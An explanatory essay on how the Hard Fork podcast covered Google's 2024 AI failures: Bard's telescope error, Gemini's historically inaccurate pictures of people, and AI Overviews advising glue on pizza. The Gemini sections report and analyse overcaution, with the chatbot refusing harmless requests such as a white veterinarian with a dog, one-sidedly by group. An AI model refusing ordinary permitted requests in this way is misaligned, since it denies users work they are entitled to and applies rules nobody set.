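# Hard Fork on Google's AI failures of 2024: Gemini's images and AI Overviews

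## The podcast and Google's AI launches before 2024

Hard Fork was a weekly technology podcast that *The New York Times* published from the autumn of 2022 until September 2026. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *Times*, hosted it with Casey Newton, a former editor at *The Verge* who founded and writes Platformer, an independent newsletter about technology companies. In 2024 they covered two public failures of Google's AI products. In February the company's chatbot, Gemini, drew historically inaccurate pictures of people, and in May the AI-written summaries above its search results told users to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. In the episode *Google Eats Rocks, a Win for A.I. Interpretability and Safety Vibe Check*, Newton placed both in a series of bad launches and saw "kind of an escalation in how bad things have gotten". He began the series with Google's earlier chatbot, Bard,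 which made a mistake about a telescope in February 2023.

### The show and its three Google episodes

Newton (2026), in *What was Hard Fork?*, recalls that he and Roose pitched the podcast in 2021 expecting to cover cryptocurrency. By the time it launched, crypto was in decline, and a few weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI became the show's main subject for most of its run. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google came on regularly, including Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Longform's list of early episodes includes his March 2023 interview about Bard. Newton opens his 2026 column by disclosing that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Google. He and Roose have since moved to Machine Gods, a twice-weekly show that NPR (2026), the American public radio network, announced in September.

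When Hard Fork launched, its hosts promised a "smart, casual conversation", along with news, interviews and analysis (Podcast Business Journal, 2022). Newton credits the founding producer, Davis Land, with the idea that listeners should always hear someone laugh before the theme music. The joking continues through the news segments. When Newton asked his co-host in May 2024 what an exoplanet is (a planet outside our solar system), Roose replied that it was "a planet that signs its letters with a hug and a kiss". Quotes from the show therefore need context, because the hosts exaggerate for a laugh and then make a claim they mean. They also treated their opinions as provisional. "We can change our minds," Roose told Longform, a podcast about journalism, contrasting this with the permanent feel of print.

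Three episodes matter here, all released on Fridays:

- **23 February 2024.** The New York Times' *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis* (2024) is an interview of nearly an hour with the head of Google's AI division. The subjects are Google's newest models, the existential risks of AI, and when Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person across the board. The hosts recorded it on the Wednesday. In its notes to the episode The New York Times added that Google had since suspended Gemini's pictures of people, so the interview predates that decision.
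- **1 March 2024.** "Gemini's Culture War" has the hosts' own discussion of the pictures. The New York Times lists two further segments, one with the journalist Kara Swisher about her memoir and one with the legal scholar Daphne Keller about free-speech cases at the US Supreme Court.
- **31 May 2024.** The New York Times' *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* begins with the search summaries and a leak of internal Google documents about search. Josh Batson of Anthropic then explains an advance in interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. A round-up of AI safety news closes the episode.

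A full transcript of the May episode is available, but for the other two, the show notes are far easier to find than the hosts' words. The *Times* made the May transcript with speech recognition software, had people review it, and asks readers to check the audio before quoting. The request is reasonable because the transcript gives the name of the newsletter *Today in Tabs* as "Today and Tabs". An error this small doesn't change an argument, but quotations from the show may be slightly inexact.

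### Google after ChatGPT

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Within weeks, Grant and Metz reported in the *Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red". Management was alarmed even though Google's own researchers had developed the method behind ChatGPT and the company already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could have competed with it. LaMDA had made the news in the summer of 2022, when a Google engineer wrongly claimed it was sentient.

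Google lacked a good reason to release it. Advertising had brought in more than 80 percent of the company's revenue the year before, and a search page earns money when people click on advertising links. A chatbot that answers the question outright gives them less reason to click. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who runs a startup in the same field, called this "a business model issue". A release could also hurt Google's reputation, because chatbots then mixed fact with fiction and could produce abusive or biased text. Grant and Metz observed that a newer company could accept complaints in exchange for growth more easily than Google could.

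Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, gave a similar account at Stanford three years later. Search Engine Land's report on the talk, *Sergey Brin*, quotes him as saying that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". He also admitted that the company had invested too little in the technology. Brin was speaking with hindsight, and excessive caution is an easy fault for a founder to admit. But his account agrees with what Grant and Metz reported at the time, and both suggest that Google changed course sharply in December 2022.

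Pichai upended the work of numerous groups at Google to respond to ChatGPT, according to a memo and an audio recording that the *Times* obtained. Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety (which handles harmful content) and other departments to help develop and release AI products until a company conference expected in May 2023. Managers also asked employees to build image-generating products like OpenAI's DALL-E. Both products that failed in 2024, Gemini's image generator and AI Overviews, have roots in this period.

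### Bard and the telescope

Google announced Bard on Monday, 6 February 2023. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, described an experimental service running on a small version of LaMDA. He opened it that day to "trusted testers" only and promised it to the public "in the coming weeks". He also promised that Google would use outside feedback and internal testing to ensure Bard's answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". He said Search would also get AI features that condense complex information.

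One of Pichai's examples of Bard's usefulness was explaining discoveries by NASA's James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old, and Google used the same example in an animated advertisement on Twitter. In the advertisement, which Olson (2023) describes in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, somebody asks Bard which new Webb discoveries to tell a nine-year-old about. One of the bullet points in Bard's answer credits the telescope with the very first pictures of exoplanets. This was false, because the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took the first such picture in 2004, seventeen years before Webb launched. Users pointed out that Google could have checked the claim with a Google search.

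Reuters first reported the error, and on Wednesday, 8 February, Google's parent company Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value. Olson writes that the shares fell by as much as 9 percent, "balancing out by the day's close". According to the Reuters report, published in The EastAfrican as *Alphabet shares dive after Google's chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023), they were roughly flat only in after-hours trading, following the day's loss, which fits the $100 billion figure better. Reuters also attributed the fall to Google's launch event in Paris that Wednesday, which disappointed investors in the same week that Microsoft announced it would build ChatGPT's technology into its search engine, Bing. Popular accounts that blame the whole loss on one wrong sentence about a planet therefore overstate its effect.

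Newton's retelling on the show also needs a correction. He spoke of "the release of Google Bard" in February 2023, but Google only announced Bard that month. Fortune (2023) reported in early April that Google had "only recently" opened it to the public. The difference matters for his idea of an escalation. The telescope error appeared in an advertisement, for which Google had chosen the question and could have checked the answer. The 2024 errors appeared in working products, in response to whatever the public typed. The telescope error was arguably more embarrassing, since a single fact-check would have prevented it, but it posed almost no risk to users.

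### How a chatbot comes to make such a mistake

Bard ran on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or respond to text. During training, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage whose remainder is hidden. The training software compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. Over an enormous number of passages, the model learns grammar, style and many facts. A user then enters a prompt, a written request for an answer or an image. The model produces a likely next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

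No step in that loop checks the finished sentence against the facts. True sentences are often likely, which is why chatbots are useful, but false ones can be likely too. IFLScience suggested that Bard had muddled recent headlines about Webb's first picture of an exoplanet, which *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion* identifies as HIP 65426 b. "Webb took its first picture of an exoplanet" is true. Changing "its" to "the" makes the sentence false, though it reads just as smoothly. This is an outsider's guess about what went wrong inside Bard, but the method could be expected to produce this kind of mistake. Pichai wrote that Bard also drew on information from the web, which gives a model fresher text, but the model can still misread it.

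A program that continues text well is not yet a good assistant, because the text it learned from includes insults, jokes and lies. Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its makers and users intend, within acceptable limits. Makers and users don't always intend the same thing, and somebody has to set those limits.

One common method of alignment is training from human feedback. Take the question from the Bard advertisement, and suppose the model writes two answers:

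- **Answer A:** "The Webb telescope took the very first picture of a planet outside our solar system."
- **Answer B:** "The Webb telescope has taken its first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Another telescope took the first one ever, in 2004."

A person reads answers A and B and marks B as better. After many thousands of comparisons, the developers train a second program to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The usual formula bases its prediction only on the gap between the two scores. If B scores one point above A, the predicted chance that a person prefers B is about 73 percent, and if B scores two points above A, it is about 88 percent. The developers then adjust the language model to produce more high-scoring answers.

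In the same example, a rater who doesn't know about 2004 might well choose A, which is shorter and more exciting for a child, and training would then push the model toward the error. The method trains a model to give answers that raters like, or that the company has instructed them to favor. It makes the model more accurate only to the extent that raters notice errors.

### From Bard to Gemini

Google replaced the technology behind Bard within the year. In *Introducing Gemini*, published on 6 December 2023, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) presented a family of models in three sizes: Nano for phones, Pro for general use and Ultra for the hardest tasks. Google had trained them from the start on images, audio and video as well as text. Ultra beat the best previous results on 30 of 32 standard academic tests. That day, Google switched Bard to a version of Pro for use in English in more than 170 countries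 and territories.

Google held Ultra back. Hassabis wrote that it was still going through safety checks, including attempts by outside testers to make it misbehave, and further training from human feedback. He described Gemini's safety evaluations as the most comprehensive of any Google model yet, "including for bias and toxicity", and mentioned filters against violent content and negative stereotypes. He listed factual accuracy among the known problems Google was still working on. By its own account, then, Google was checking closely for offensive content and stereotypes two months before it got into trouble over its chatbot's pictures of people.

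Newton interviewed both men around the launch. In Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, he judged Pro to be Google's answer to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model generation behind ChatGPT at its release. If he was right, Google's public chatbot was, after a year of work, roughly as capable as ChatGPT had been at launch. Newton also reminded Pichai of an earlier remark that he wouldn't mind if AI development slowed a little. Pichai now found the pace exciting, though he expected moments when everyone could "take a breather and catch up".

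Nine weeks later, on 8 February 2024, Hsiao (2024) announced in *Bard becomes Gemini* that Google was retiring the name Bard, releasing a phone app and selling Ultra in a subscription at $19.99 a month. By then Ultra had been through outside testing and training from human feedback. Hsiao also briefly mentioned that the chatbot could create images, a feature Google had announced the week before. When Newton spoke on the show of "the launch of Gemini", he was combining three events. The models launched in December, image generation followed around the start of February, and the chatbot took the Gemini name a week after that. Users had been able to make pictures for roughly three weeks when Google stopped Gemini from drawing people.

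## Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

In a post on 1 February 2024 for readers in the Middle East and North Africa, Google introduced its chatbot's image generation as a way to "help more ideas come to life" (*Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features*).

### From the first complaints to Pichai's memo

The trouble began in the week of 19 February, when a former Google employee complained on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. He posted the results of prompts such as "generate a picture of a Swedish woman", and nearly all the women appeared to be people of color. Right-wing accounts took up the complaint and began asking Gemini for pictures of historical figures. Images of non-white founding fathers, popes, Vikings and German soldiers of the 1940s soon spread online.

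On Wednesday 21 February, Robertson tried some of these prompts for The Verge and reported mixed results in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*. Gemini drew almost all the founding fathers as white. Asked for a US senator from the 1800s, it drew what looked like Black and Native American women, although the first woman in the Senate, who was white, served in 1922. The desktop version refused to draw a German soldier from 1943, but the app on a colleague's phone drew some, apparently a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman.

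In its first statement, that same Wednesday, Google admitted "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" but said that drawing a wide range of people was generally a good thing. On Thursday morning the company paused all pictures of people. By then, Newton wrote in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, the *New York Post* had put the story on its cover, and House Republicans had reposted the cover with the caption "Joe Biden's America".

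Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president whose responsibilities included Google Search, gave the fullest public explanation on Friday. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) apologized and named two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for "cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

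Alphabet's shares fell more than 4 percent when the stock market reopened on Monday, according to Shortform's *The Miseducation of Google’s A.I* (2024), a summary of a podcast episode about the affair. Alphabet was worth about $1.7 trillion, so the loss was roughly $70 billion, somewhat less than in the week of Bard's telescope error. As with Bard, it is impossible to tell from the share price how much of the fall the pictures caused.

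In a memo to staff on Tuesday 27 February, which Semafor published and Google confirmed, Pichai wrote that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called "completely unacceptable". He was referring to text as well as images, so he conceded more than Raghavan had four days earlier. He didn't specify the direction of the bias. Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, paraphrased him as admitting favoritism toward ethnic minorities, but none of the sentences Hetzner quotes contains that admission.

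The Star's *Google CEO blasts ‘unacceptable’ Gemini image generation failure* (2024) lists the remedies Pichai promised, including structural changes, improved launch processes and "robust evals and red-teaming". Evals are standard tests that developers run on a model, and red-teaming means having people try to make it misbehave. Either should have caught the fault, since typing "Vikings" was enough to trigger it.

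### How the soldiers came about

An image generator learns from an enormous number of captioned pictures, then draws whatever best fits the words of a prompt. If most of the pictures captioned "CEO" show white men, a white man is the best fit, and the model may draw white men even more often than they appear in those pictures. According to Phan's essay for the Australian Academy of the Humanities, *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produced white men 97 percent of the time for prompts like "CEO" or "director". At that rate, four separate requests would all produce white men about 89 percent of the time.

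Stereotypes affect other groups too. Robertson cites a *Washington Post* investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" produced images of only white people, almost all of them men, while "a person at social services" produced images of what looked like only people of color.

Developers can collect better pictures and train the model again, but that is slow and expensive. OpenAI found a cheaper method for DALL-E 2, adding words such as "African", "Asian" or "Latin" to the user's prompt before the image model received it. This is prompt rewriting, or prompt transformation, as Roose and Phan call it. It changes only the request and leaves the model as skewed as before.

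A chatbot can easily rewrite image requests because it already has a language model between the user and the image model. The language model can expand a short request, following a standing instruction the user never sees, and the image model generates the picture from the expanded version. Gemini's image model was Imagen 2.

Suppose the hidden instruction is "When a picture includes people, vary their ethnicity and gender", and a user types "a German soldier in 1943". The instruction and the rewritten prompts below are invented.

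1. Without rewriting, Imagen 2 receives the user's own words. Nearly all the relevant pictures it learned from show white men, so it draws white men.
2. With rewriting, the language model notices that the picture will include a person and applies the instruction. It sends three descriptions: "a German soldier in 1943, a white man", "a German soldier in 1943, a Black man" and "a German soldier in 1943, an Asian woman".
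3. Imagen 2 draws all three as described, and the user sees a Wehrmacht that never existed.

The mistake is in the instruction, not the image model. The instruction works well for "a doctor" or "someone walking a dog", but it has no exception for prompts where the historical record limits who can accurately be shown. Writing that exception is harder than it sounds. Two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, served in the US Senate in the 1870s, so a picture of a Black senator from the 1800s shows something rare but accurate, while a picture of a Native American woman as a senator from that period is false. A rule that turns variety off for anything before 1950 would exclude senators like Revels and Bruce.

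The evidence for prompt rewriting is good. Newton reported it as fact on the day of the pause. One of Robertson's screenshots also seems to show it, because Gemini introduced its senators as "diverse US senators from the 1800s" when the request contained nothing about diversity. Raghavan didn't mention rewriting in his post and wrote only that Google had "tuned" the feature, which could also mean changes to the model's training. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, at first blamed excessive training from human feedback.

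### Why Gemini refused to draw white people

Rewriting prompts explains why Gemini drew an Asian woman in a German uniform, but not why it declined some requests outright, since adding a word to a prompt does not block it. Newton's column attributed the refusals to the rewriting. A day later, Raghavan gave a separate explanation, that the model had wrongly come to treat "some very anodyne prompts as sensitive". He gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request that Gemini should always fulfill.

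Some of the refusals may have come from Google hurriedly blocking prompts that had gone viral. That could explain why, by the time Robertson tested Gemini, it wouldn't draw Vikings for one Verge reporter but drew them for another. However, users had met refusals before that, and these followed a pattern. Hetzner reports that Gemini turned down requests for strictly white people, and other critics found that it accepted the same requests for other races.

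Raghavan's explanation is weakest on this point. A model that was too cautious in general should have refused "a Black teacher in a classroom" about as often as the white veterinarian. Gemini had probably learned, from its training or its instructions, to associate requests for white people with racist intent. This could have happened unintentionally, for example if the hateful requests used in safety training often specified white people and seldom specified anyone else. Raghavan wrote that Google "did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group", but he didn't explain how it had learned to refuse.

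### What Newton and Roose said about it

Hard Fork's timing was unlucky, because the Hassabis interview came just before the pause. The video version, The New York Times' *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI* (2024), spends about a minute and a half on the pictures, according to its chapter list. The New York Times said the following week's episode would discuss why Google had removed the feature and "the brewing culture war over artificial intelligence". Newton also covered the affair in his newsletter on the day of the pause, and Roose discussed it on another *Times* podcast two weeks later.

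Newton defended the aim of rewriting and criticized the result. Gemini serves the whole world and usually knows nothing about the person typing, he argued, so offering several kinds of people raises the chance that one of the pictures will suit. It also makes up for training data that reflects the biases of the culture it came from. He pointed out that Google hadn't invented the practice, since ChatGPT had edited his own prompts in the same way when OpenAI added DALL-E 3. But race is sometimes a matter of history, he wrote, and a chatbot that draws German soldiers of the 1930s without a single white one "is making an obvious factual error". (The set that Robertson's colleague got did include one, but the point stands.)

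He thought Google's Wednesday statement suggested that the refusal to depict white people was "a bug rather than a policy choice", and he hoped the company would say so explicitly. Raghavan more or less did the next day. SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) reported that Raghavan had acknowledged a "bug", but he didn't use the word and wrote that the tuning had gone wrong. The difference matters because calling the problem a bug implies that nobody chose its cause, when Google did choose the tuning.

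Newton then proposed three remedies:

- Companies could train on more varied pictures. Adobe had paid photographers to shoot thousands of photos for its image generator, Firefly, but Newton doubted that companies reluctant to pay for content would follow.
- They could loosen the guardrails, the rules that stop a chatbot from answering. Newton thought chatbots too censorious for adults, and recalled that ChatGPT had once refused to show him a teddy bear it had drawn. We don't blame Photoshop for an offensive picture somebody makes with it, he argued, and users who find the big chatbots too strict will go to worse ones. Gab, a right-wing platform, had just launched 91 chatbots, some with instructions to deny the Holocaust.
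- They could personalize. OpenAI had given ChatGPT a memory that month, and Newton expected chatbots gradually to learn what each user wants to see.

Looser guardrails would have helped with the refusals, and were the most useful of the three for the user who wanted a white veterinarian. They wouldn't have fixed the pictures of soldiers, which Gemini hadn't refused to draw. Personalization wouldn't have fixed those either, because what the German army looked like in 1943 doesn't depend on who is asking. To fix them, Google needed to give the rewriting step some way to detect when it should stop. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Newton that this was "solvable" with a lot of work.

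Roose discussed the affair on 7 March on The Daily, the *Times*' main news podcast. According to Shortform's summary, he described three ways to reduce bias: more varied training data, human feedback and prompt transformation. The first two change the model itself, while prompt transformation rewrites each request as it comes in. That makes it the quickest to add or remove, but also the bluntest, because a single instruction applies to every prompt about people.

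Shortform also recounts an incident from 2015, when Google Photos labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Google has since used it as a reference point when developing new AI. That history makes Gemini's tuning easier to understand, because Google's staff had good reason to guard against another such humiliation and much less experience of overcorrecting.

According to its description, The New York Times' episode *The Miseducation of Google's A.I.* covers the debate over whether social values should guide AI, "and if so, whose values they should be". Leaving an image model alone doesn't avoid the problem, because a model that draws 97 white men for every 100 CEOs also presents a view of the world, one inherited from its training images. Google had to choose some default for a prompt like "an American woman", and any default will annoy somebody. It didn't have to choose one for the Wehrmacht,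 because what those soldiers looked like is a matter of historical record.

### Was it ideology?

Several critics thought that calling the problem a "bug" let Google off too lightly. When the complaints concerned only pictures, Thompson accused Google of timidity, saying it had distorted history because it feared bad press. He changed his diagnosis within days, after users turned to Gemini's written answers. Gemini wouldn't help promote meat or write a brief about fossil fuels, and it had trouble saying whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had done more harm. The pollster Nate Silver said the chatbot had "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors".

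Thompson reasoned that openly expressing such opinions isn't timid, so the cause had to be Google's culture. He compared Google to Microsoft, whose employees held a mock funeral for the iPhone in 2010. He argued that years of monopoly had let Microsoft's staff believe they had beaten Apple, and that a monopoly in search had let some of Google's staff believe they had an obligation to tell users what to think. He wanted Google to remove employees who were pursuing a political program and the managers who had let them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai".

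Douthat (2024), in *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, a column for the *Times*, reached a similar diagnosis by comparing Gemini's answers. Gemini would argue for having no children but not for having a large family. It refused a recipe for foie gras on ethical grounds but treated cannibalism as morally ambiguous. Douthat wrote that the term "woke A.I." was "a technical description" of this behavior. He argued that people could laugh at Gemini and use something else if chatbots remained a better kind of search engine, but that the politics of the companies' employees would be a serious matter if the companies were right that they were building something "nearly godlike".

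In *Google’s Gemini Tells Us Exactly What’s Wrong with Silicon Valley*, Baker (2024) went furthest, arguing on his podcast that the images were entirely deliberate. Silver made the point more carefully, writing that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed" and that Google should have expected the result because drawing Vikings or hockey players was an ordinary use of the product.

The evidence supports Silver's version better than Baker's. Google did deliberately tell its system to vary the people it drew, as Raghavan acknowledged. But nobody has produced a sign that anyone at Google wanted Black and Asian Nazis, and it is hard to see what political aim such images would serve. Robertson noted that the images of female senators in the 19th century erase a real history of discrimination, which a progressive would not want. OpenAI used the same technique, which also counts against an explanation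 that depends on Google's culture.

The one-sided refusals and the written answers are better evidence for Thompson and Douthat. They lean the same way across unrelated subjects, and neither of Raghavan's two faults explains why. Still, critics shared the most absurd answers, and a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the screenshots don't show how often Gemini gave them. The lean also doesn't prove that anyone intended it. If the human raters, or the people who write their guidelines, mostly share one outlook, the model will pick it up even if no one means it to. That would still be a fault in Google's culture, but a different one from activists pursuing an agenda, and firing people would do little to fix it. The wording of the hidden instruction and the raters' guidelines could settle whether the lean was deliberate, but Google has published neither.

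### The return of the feature

At the time of Pichai's memo, The Decoder's *Google boss Pichai calls history-distorting AI images "completely unacceptable"* reported that Google expected to restore the feature in a few weeks. It took six months. Google brought back pictures of people in August 2024, starting with paying subscribers and using a newer image model, Imagen 3.

A better image model can't fix this fault by itself, because Imagen 2 drew what the rewritten prompts described. To find out whether Google has fixed the rewriting step, a tester would need to compare similar prompts that call for different treatment. "A German soldier in 1943" should produce white men, and "a German soldier today" should produce some variety. "A veterinarian with a dog" leaves the person's race to the model, whereas "a white veterinarian with a dog" specifies it. Testing only the prompts that went viral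 would prove little, because a model that drew only white people would pass nearly all of them.

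## AI Overviews and the glue on pizza, May 2024

Google's next failure was in a product that far more people used than Gemini. On 14 May 2024, the company announced at its annual developer conference that AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, would go to everyone in the United States. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reported that hundreds of millions of people would have them by the following week, and that Google planned to reach more than a billion by the end of the year. Overviews appeared above ordinary search results whether or not people wanted them, whereas Gemini had produced its false pictures only when people opened the chatbot and asked for an image.

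### The answers that spread

By 23 May, when Fortune (2024) reported on the glue answer, social media was full of screenshots. Newton and Roose went through the best-known ones in the episode of 31 May:

- Asked how many rocks a person should eat, Google recommended at least one small rock a day. Newton had checked this one himself.
- Asked how to make cheese stick to pizza, it suggested non-toxic glue.
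- It advised against using gasoline to cook spaghetti faster, but offered gasoline as a way to make the dish spicy.
- It counted 17 white presidents out of 42. Newton objected that there had been 46. (The usual numbering counts Grover Cleveland twice, so 45 men had held the office, and all but one were white.)
- It named Barack Obama as the first Muslim president. Obama is a Christian.

The Obama answer was the least funny of these and could probably do the most harm, because while almost everyone knows not to eat rocks, many Americans already believed the rumor about Obama's religion.

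### From a Reddit joke to the top of the page

An Overview depends on two systems. Google's search engine first fetches web pages that match the query, which is retrieval, and a language model then writes a summary from them. The glue answer came about roughly like this:

1. Somebody searches for help with cheese that won't stick to pizza.
2. Google's ranking systems look for pages about that problem and find an eleven-year-old Reddit thread on exactly that subject. As a match for the query, it is excellent.
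3. The language model receives text from the thread, including a comment by a user called fucksmith. He recommends mixing glue into the sauce and adds, as The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* quotes him, that it will give the pizza "a little unique flavor". Apart from that, the comment reads like a real cooking tip, with an ingredient, an amount and a reason.
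4. The model writes its summary, which recommends "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" for more tackiness. The username and the joke about flavor have disappeared.

Google hasn't published what the model received, so the third step is an inference, though a safe one given how closely the two texts agree. Futurism found that the top comment in the thread, which a person would have seen first, gave a sensible answer, "Too much sauce, bro".

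404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* connected the answer to Google's annual payment for Reddit's content, but Google's search engine had indexed Reddit for years and could have found the comment without the deal.

The glue answer accurately summarized a comment that was itself wrong, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. In contrast, the model probably made up or garbled Bard's false claim about the telescope. An Overview therefore needs both a correct source page and a summary that matches it.

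A summary can also misreport a reliable source. Two years later, Google's system was asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 *Times* article, the Overview linked to the organization's list of members, which included Ma, but said there was no record of his induction. The Obama answer may be another example, since a page that debunks the rumor contains all the words needed to repeat it.

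*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of 55,393 queries, suggests that unreliable sources and unfaithful summaries are largely independent problems. Better sources alone would not make the summaries more faithful, and a perfectly faithful model would still recommend glue if it were summarizing the glue comment.

### Newton and Roose on the cause

Newton took the errors as proof of the hosts' long-held argument that language models "truly do not know anything". Their answers are often right, he said, but they are "simply reshuffling words that they found on the internet". Roose thought the technology was only partly to blame, because he had used several AI search products, including Perplexity, a startup's rival to Google, and not all of them made such stupid mistakes. Google's model seemed to him "qualitatively worse" at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

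Newton's explanation applies to every language model, so it can't explain why one company's product did worse than another's. It also fits poorly with how chatbots behaved in 2024. A chatbot asked whether people should eat rocks, without being given any web pages, would almost certainly have said no. Whether or not that counts as knowledge, the model had picked up the right answer in training, and the retrieved page overrode it. Google had built Overviews to show only information "backed up by top web results". That rule discourages invention, but it also makes Overviews more likely to repeat a joke when the joke is the top result.

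Roose was closer to the cause, though his evidence was thin. He relied on his own use of the products, and far more people were trying to embarrass Google than Perplexity. Newton's Platformer column that week, *Google's AI search setback*, cited a *Wall Street Journal* test of five chatbots that ranked Perplexity first, ChatGPT second and Google third. The test supports Roose only indirectly, because it covered chatbots. He also blamed the model alone, although the ranking systems had chosen the pages. Later in the episode he described the fault more accurately, as the result of treating everything on the web "as equally valid and equally authoritative".

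Newton's better argument was that AI Overviews make it harder for readers to judge sources. An odd query could always turn up an odd page, he said, but people could look for a masthead or a byline and judge for themselves. An Overview compresses the pages into "AI slurry". In the glue case, seeing the username would have been enough for readers to judge the source.

### Google's statement and Reid's post

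Google had sent Newton a statement, which he read on the show. In it, Google maintained that the "vast majority" of Overviews gave high-quality information, that many of the examples were "uncommon queries", and that others were doctored or impossible to reproduce. Roose partly agreed. He said some people were trolling Google with questions nobody really asks, and he had seen obvious fakes, but he considered the number of Muslim presidents a normal thing to look up. Newton made the same distinction in his column, writing that Google's testers had probably never thought of gasoline spaghetti, but that cheese sliding off a pizza was an ordinary problem the old search engine had "handled just fine".

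Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, gave a longer answer on Thursday 30 May in Google's *AI Overviews: About last week*. She wrote that Overviews seldom made things up, and that they went wrong because they misread the query, misread the language of a page, or had little good material to work from. She called this last problem a "data void" and gave the question of how many rocks to eat as an example. Practically nobody had asked Google that before the screenshots spread, and few serious pages discussed it. A satirical article did, and a geological software company had republished it on its website.

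Newton had suggested in his column, half seriously, that Google could get a long way by removing *The Onion*, where the satire came from, from its news sources. But the Overview had linked to the software company. Blocking *The Onion* doesn't stop its jokes from coming in through other sites, where they no longer appear under its name.

Reid listed several of the more than a dozen fixes Google had made. It had improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead, and stopped showing Overviews for some queries where they hadn't helped. For health queries it had added "triggering refinements", or changes to when an Overview appears. Reid also denied that Google had ever shown some of the worst answers in circulation, about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression.

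Her figures are less reassuring than they look. Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an Overview, but those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so the rate would not include errors such as a miscount of white presidents. On accuracy, Reid wrote only that Overviews did about as well as featured snippets, the short extracts that Google had long shown above its results, and she gave no rate for either. *Google's AI Overview is flawed by design*, a critique from Ars Technica, took her post as an unwitting admission that the design was at fault. This is fair in the case of the glue answer, because a system that relies on the top results can be no better than those results.

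### Would checking the popular queries have worked?

Roose thought Google could fix the problem in the short term because search is a "fathead" product, in which a few very common queries make up a large share of searches. He cited a study in which the 500 most popular terms accounted for 8.4 percent of searches. He said Google could check perhaps 10,000 Overviews by hand, and then "the vast majority" of what people search for would have a correct one.

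His own figure suggests the opposite, since it leaves 91.6 percent of searches outside the top 500. It is consistent with Backlinko's *We Analyzed 306M Keywords. Here's What We Learned About Google Searches*, in which the top 2,000 terms account for 12.2 percent. Doubling the list twice, from 500 terms to 2,000, adds 3.8 points, or 1.9 per doubling. Reaching 10,000 takes another 2.3 doublings, which at the same rate would add about 4.4 points, for a total of roughly 17 percent.

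A later study, SparkToro's *We analyzed 332 million queries over 21 months* (2024), gives a higher number. The top 10,000 terms make up 46 percent of searches on about 130,000 American devices, excluding queries that the whole group made fewer than 100 times. The included queries account for about 121 of the roughly 200 searches each person makes per month, so the top 10,000 terms make up about 28 percent of all searches (46 percent of 121/200).

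| Most popular terms checked | Share of all searches | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 8.4% | Backlinko |
| 2,000 | 12.2% | Backlinko |
| 10,000 | about 17% | extrapolated from Backlinko |
| 10,000 | about 28% | SparkToro, adjusted for rare queries |

Even the higher estimate is far from a vast majority. Many of the top search terms are names like "YouTube" and "Gmail", which people enter to reach a website rather than get an answer. Overviews appear mainly for questions. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, they appeared for 13.7 percent of all queries but 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions.

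Roose may have meant the 10,000 most frequent Overviews, which would at least exclude searches such as "YouTube". But people phrase the same question in dozens of ways, and Google has long said that 15 percent of each day's searches are new, so nobody can check those in advance. A checked answer would also have to stay fixed, whereas Google's system may write a new one each time. Roose recognized this and said the result would be more like a "human overview" that AI had drafted.

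His second suggestion was better. He expected Google to stop showing Overviews on sensitive topics and to adjust how often they appeared, and Reid's post confirms that it did some of this. Google was able to end the embarrassment quickly, mostly by showing fewer Overviews. By the time of the recording, the notorious queries no longer produced the same answers, and Roose was barely seeing Overviews at all. In June, Fortune described a feedback loop in which the glue incident was leading to new answers about glue, but when its reporters tried such searches, no Overview appeared.

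### What happened to the forecasts

When asked what would come next, Newton correctly predicted that Google was "not going to back down". He thought it might retreat for a while, as it had with Gemini's pictures, but that the company's survival depended on AI search. In his column, he also correctly predicted that the answers would improve.

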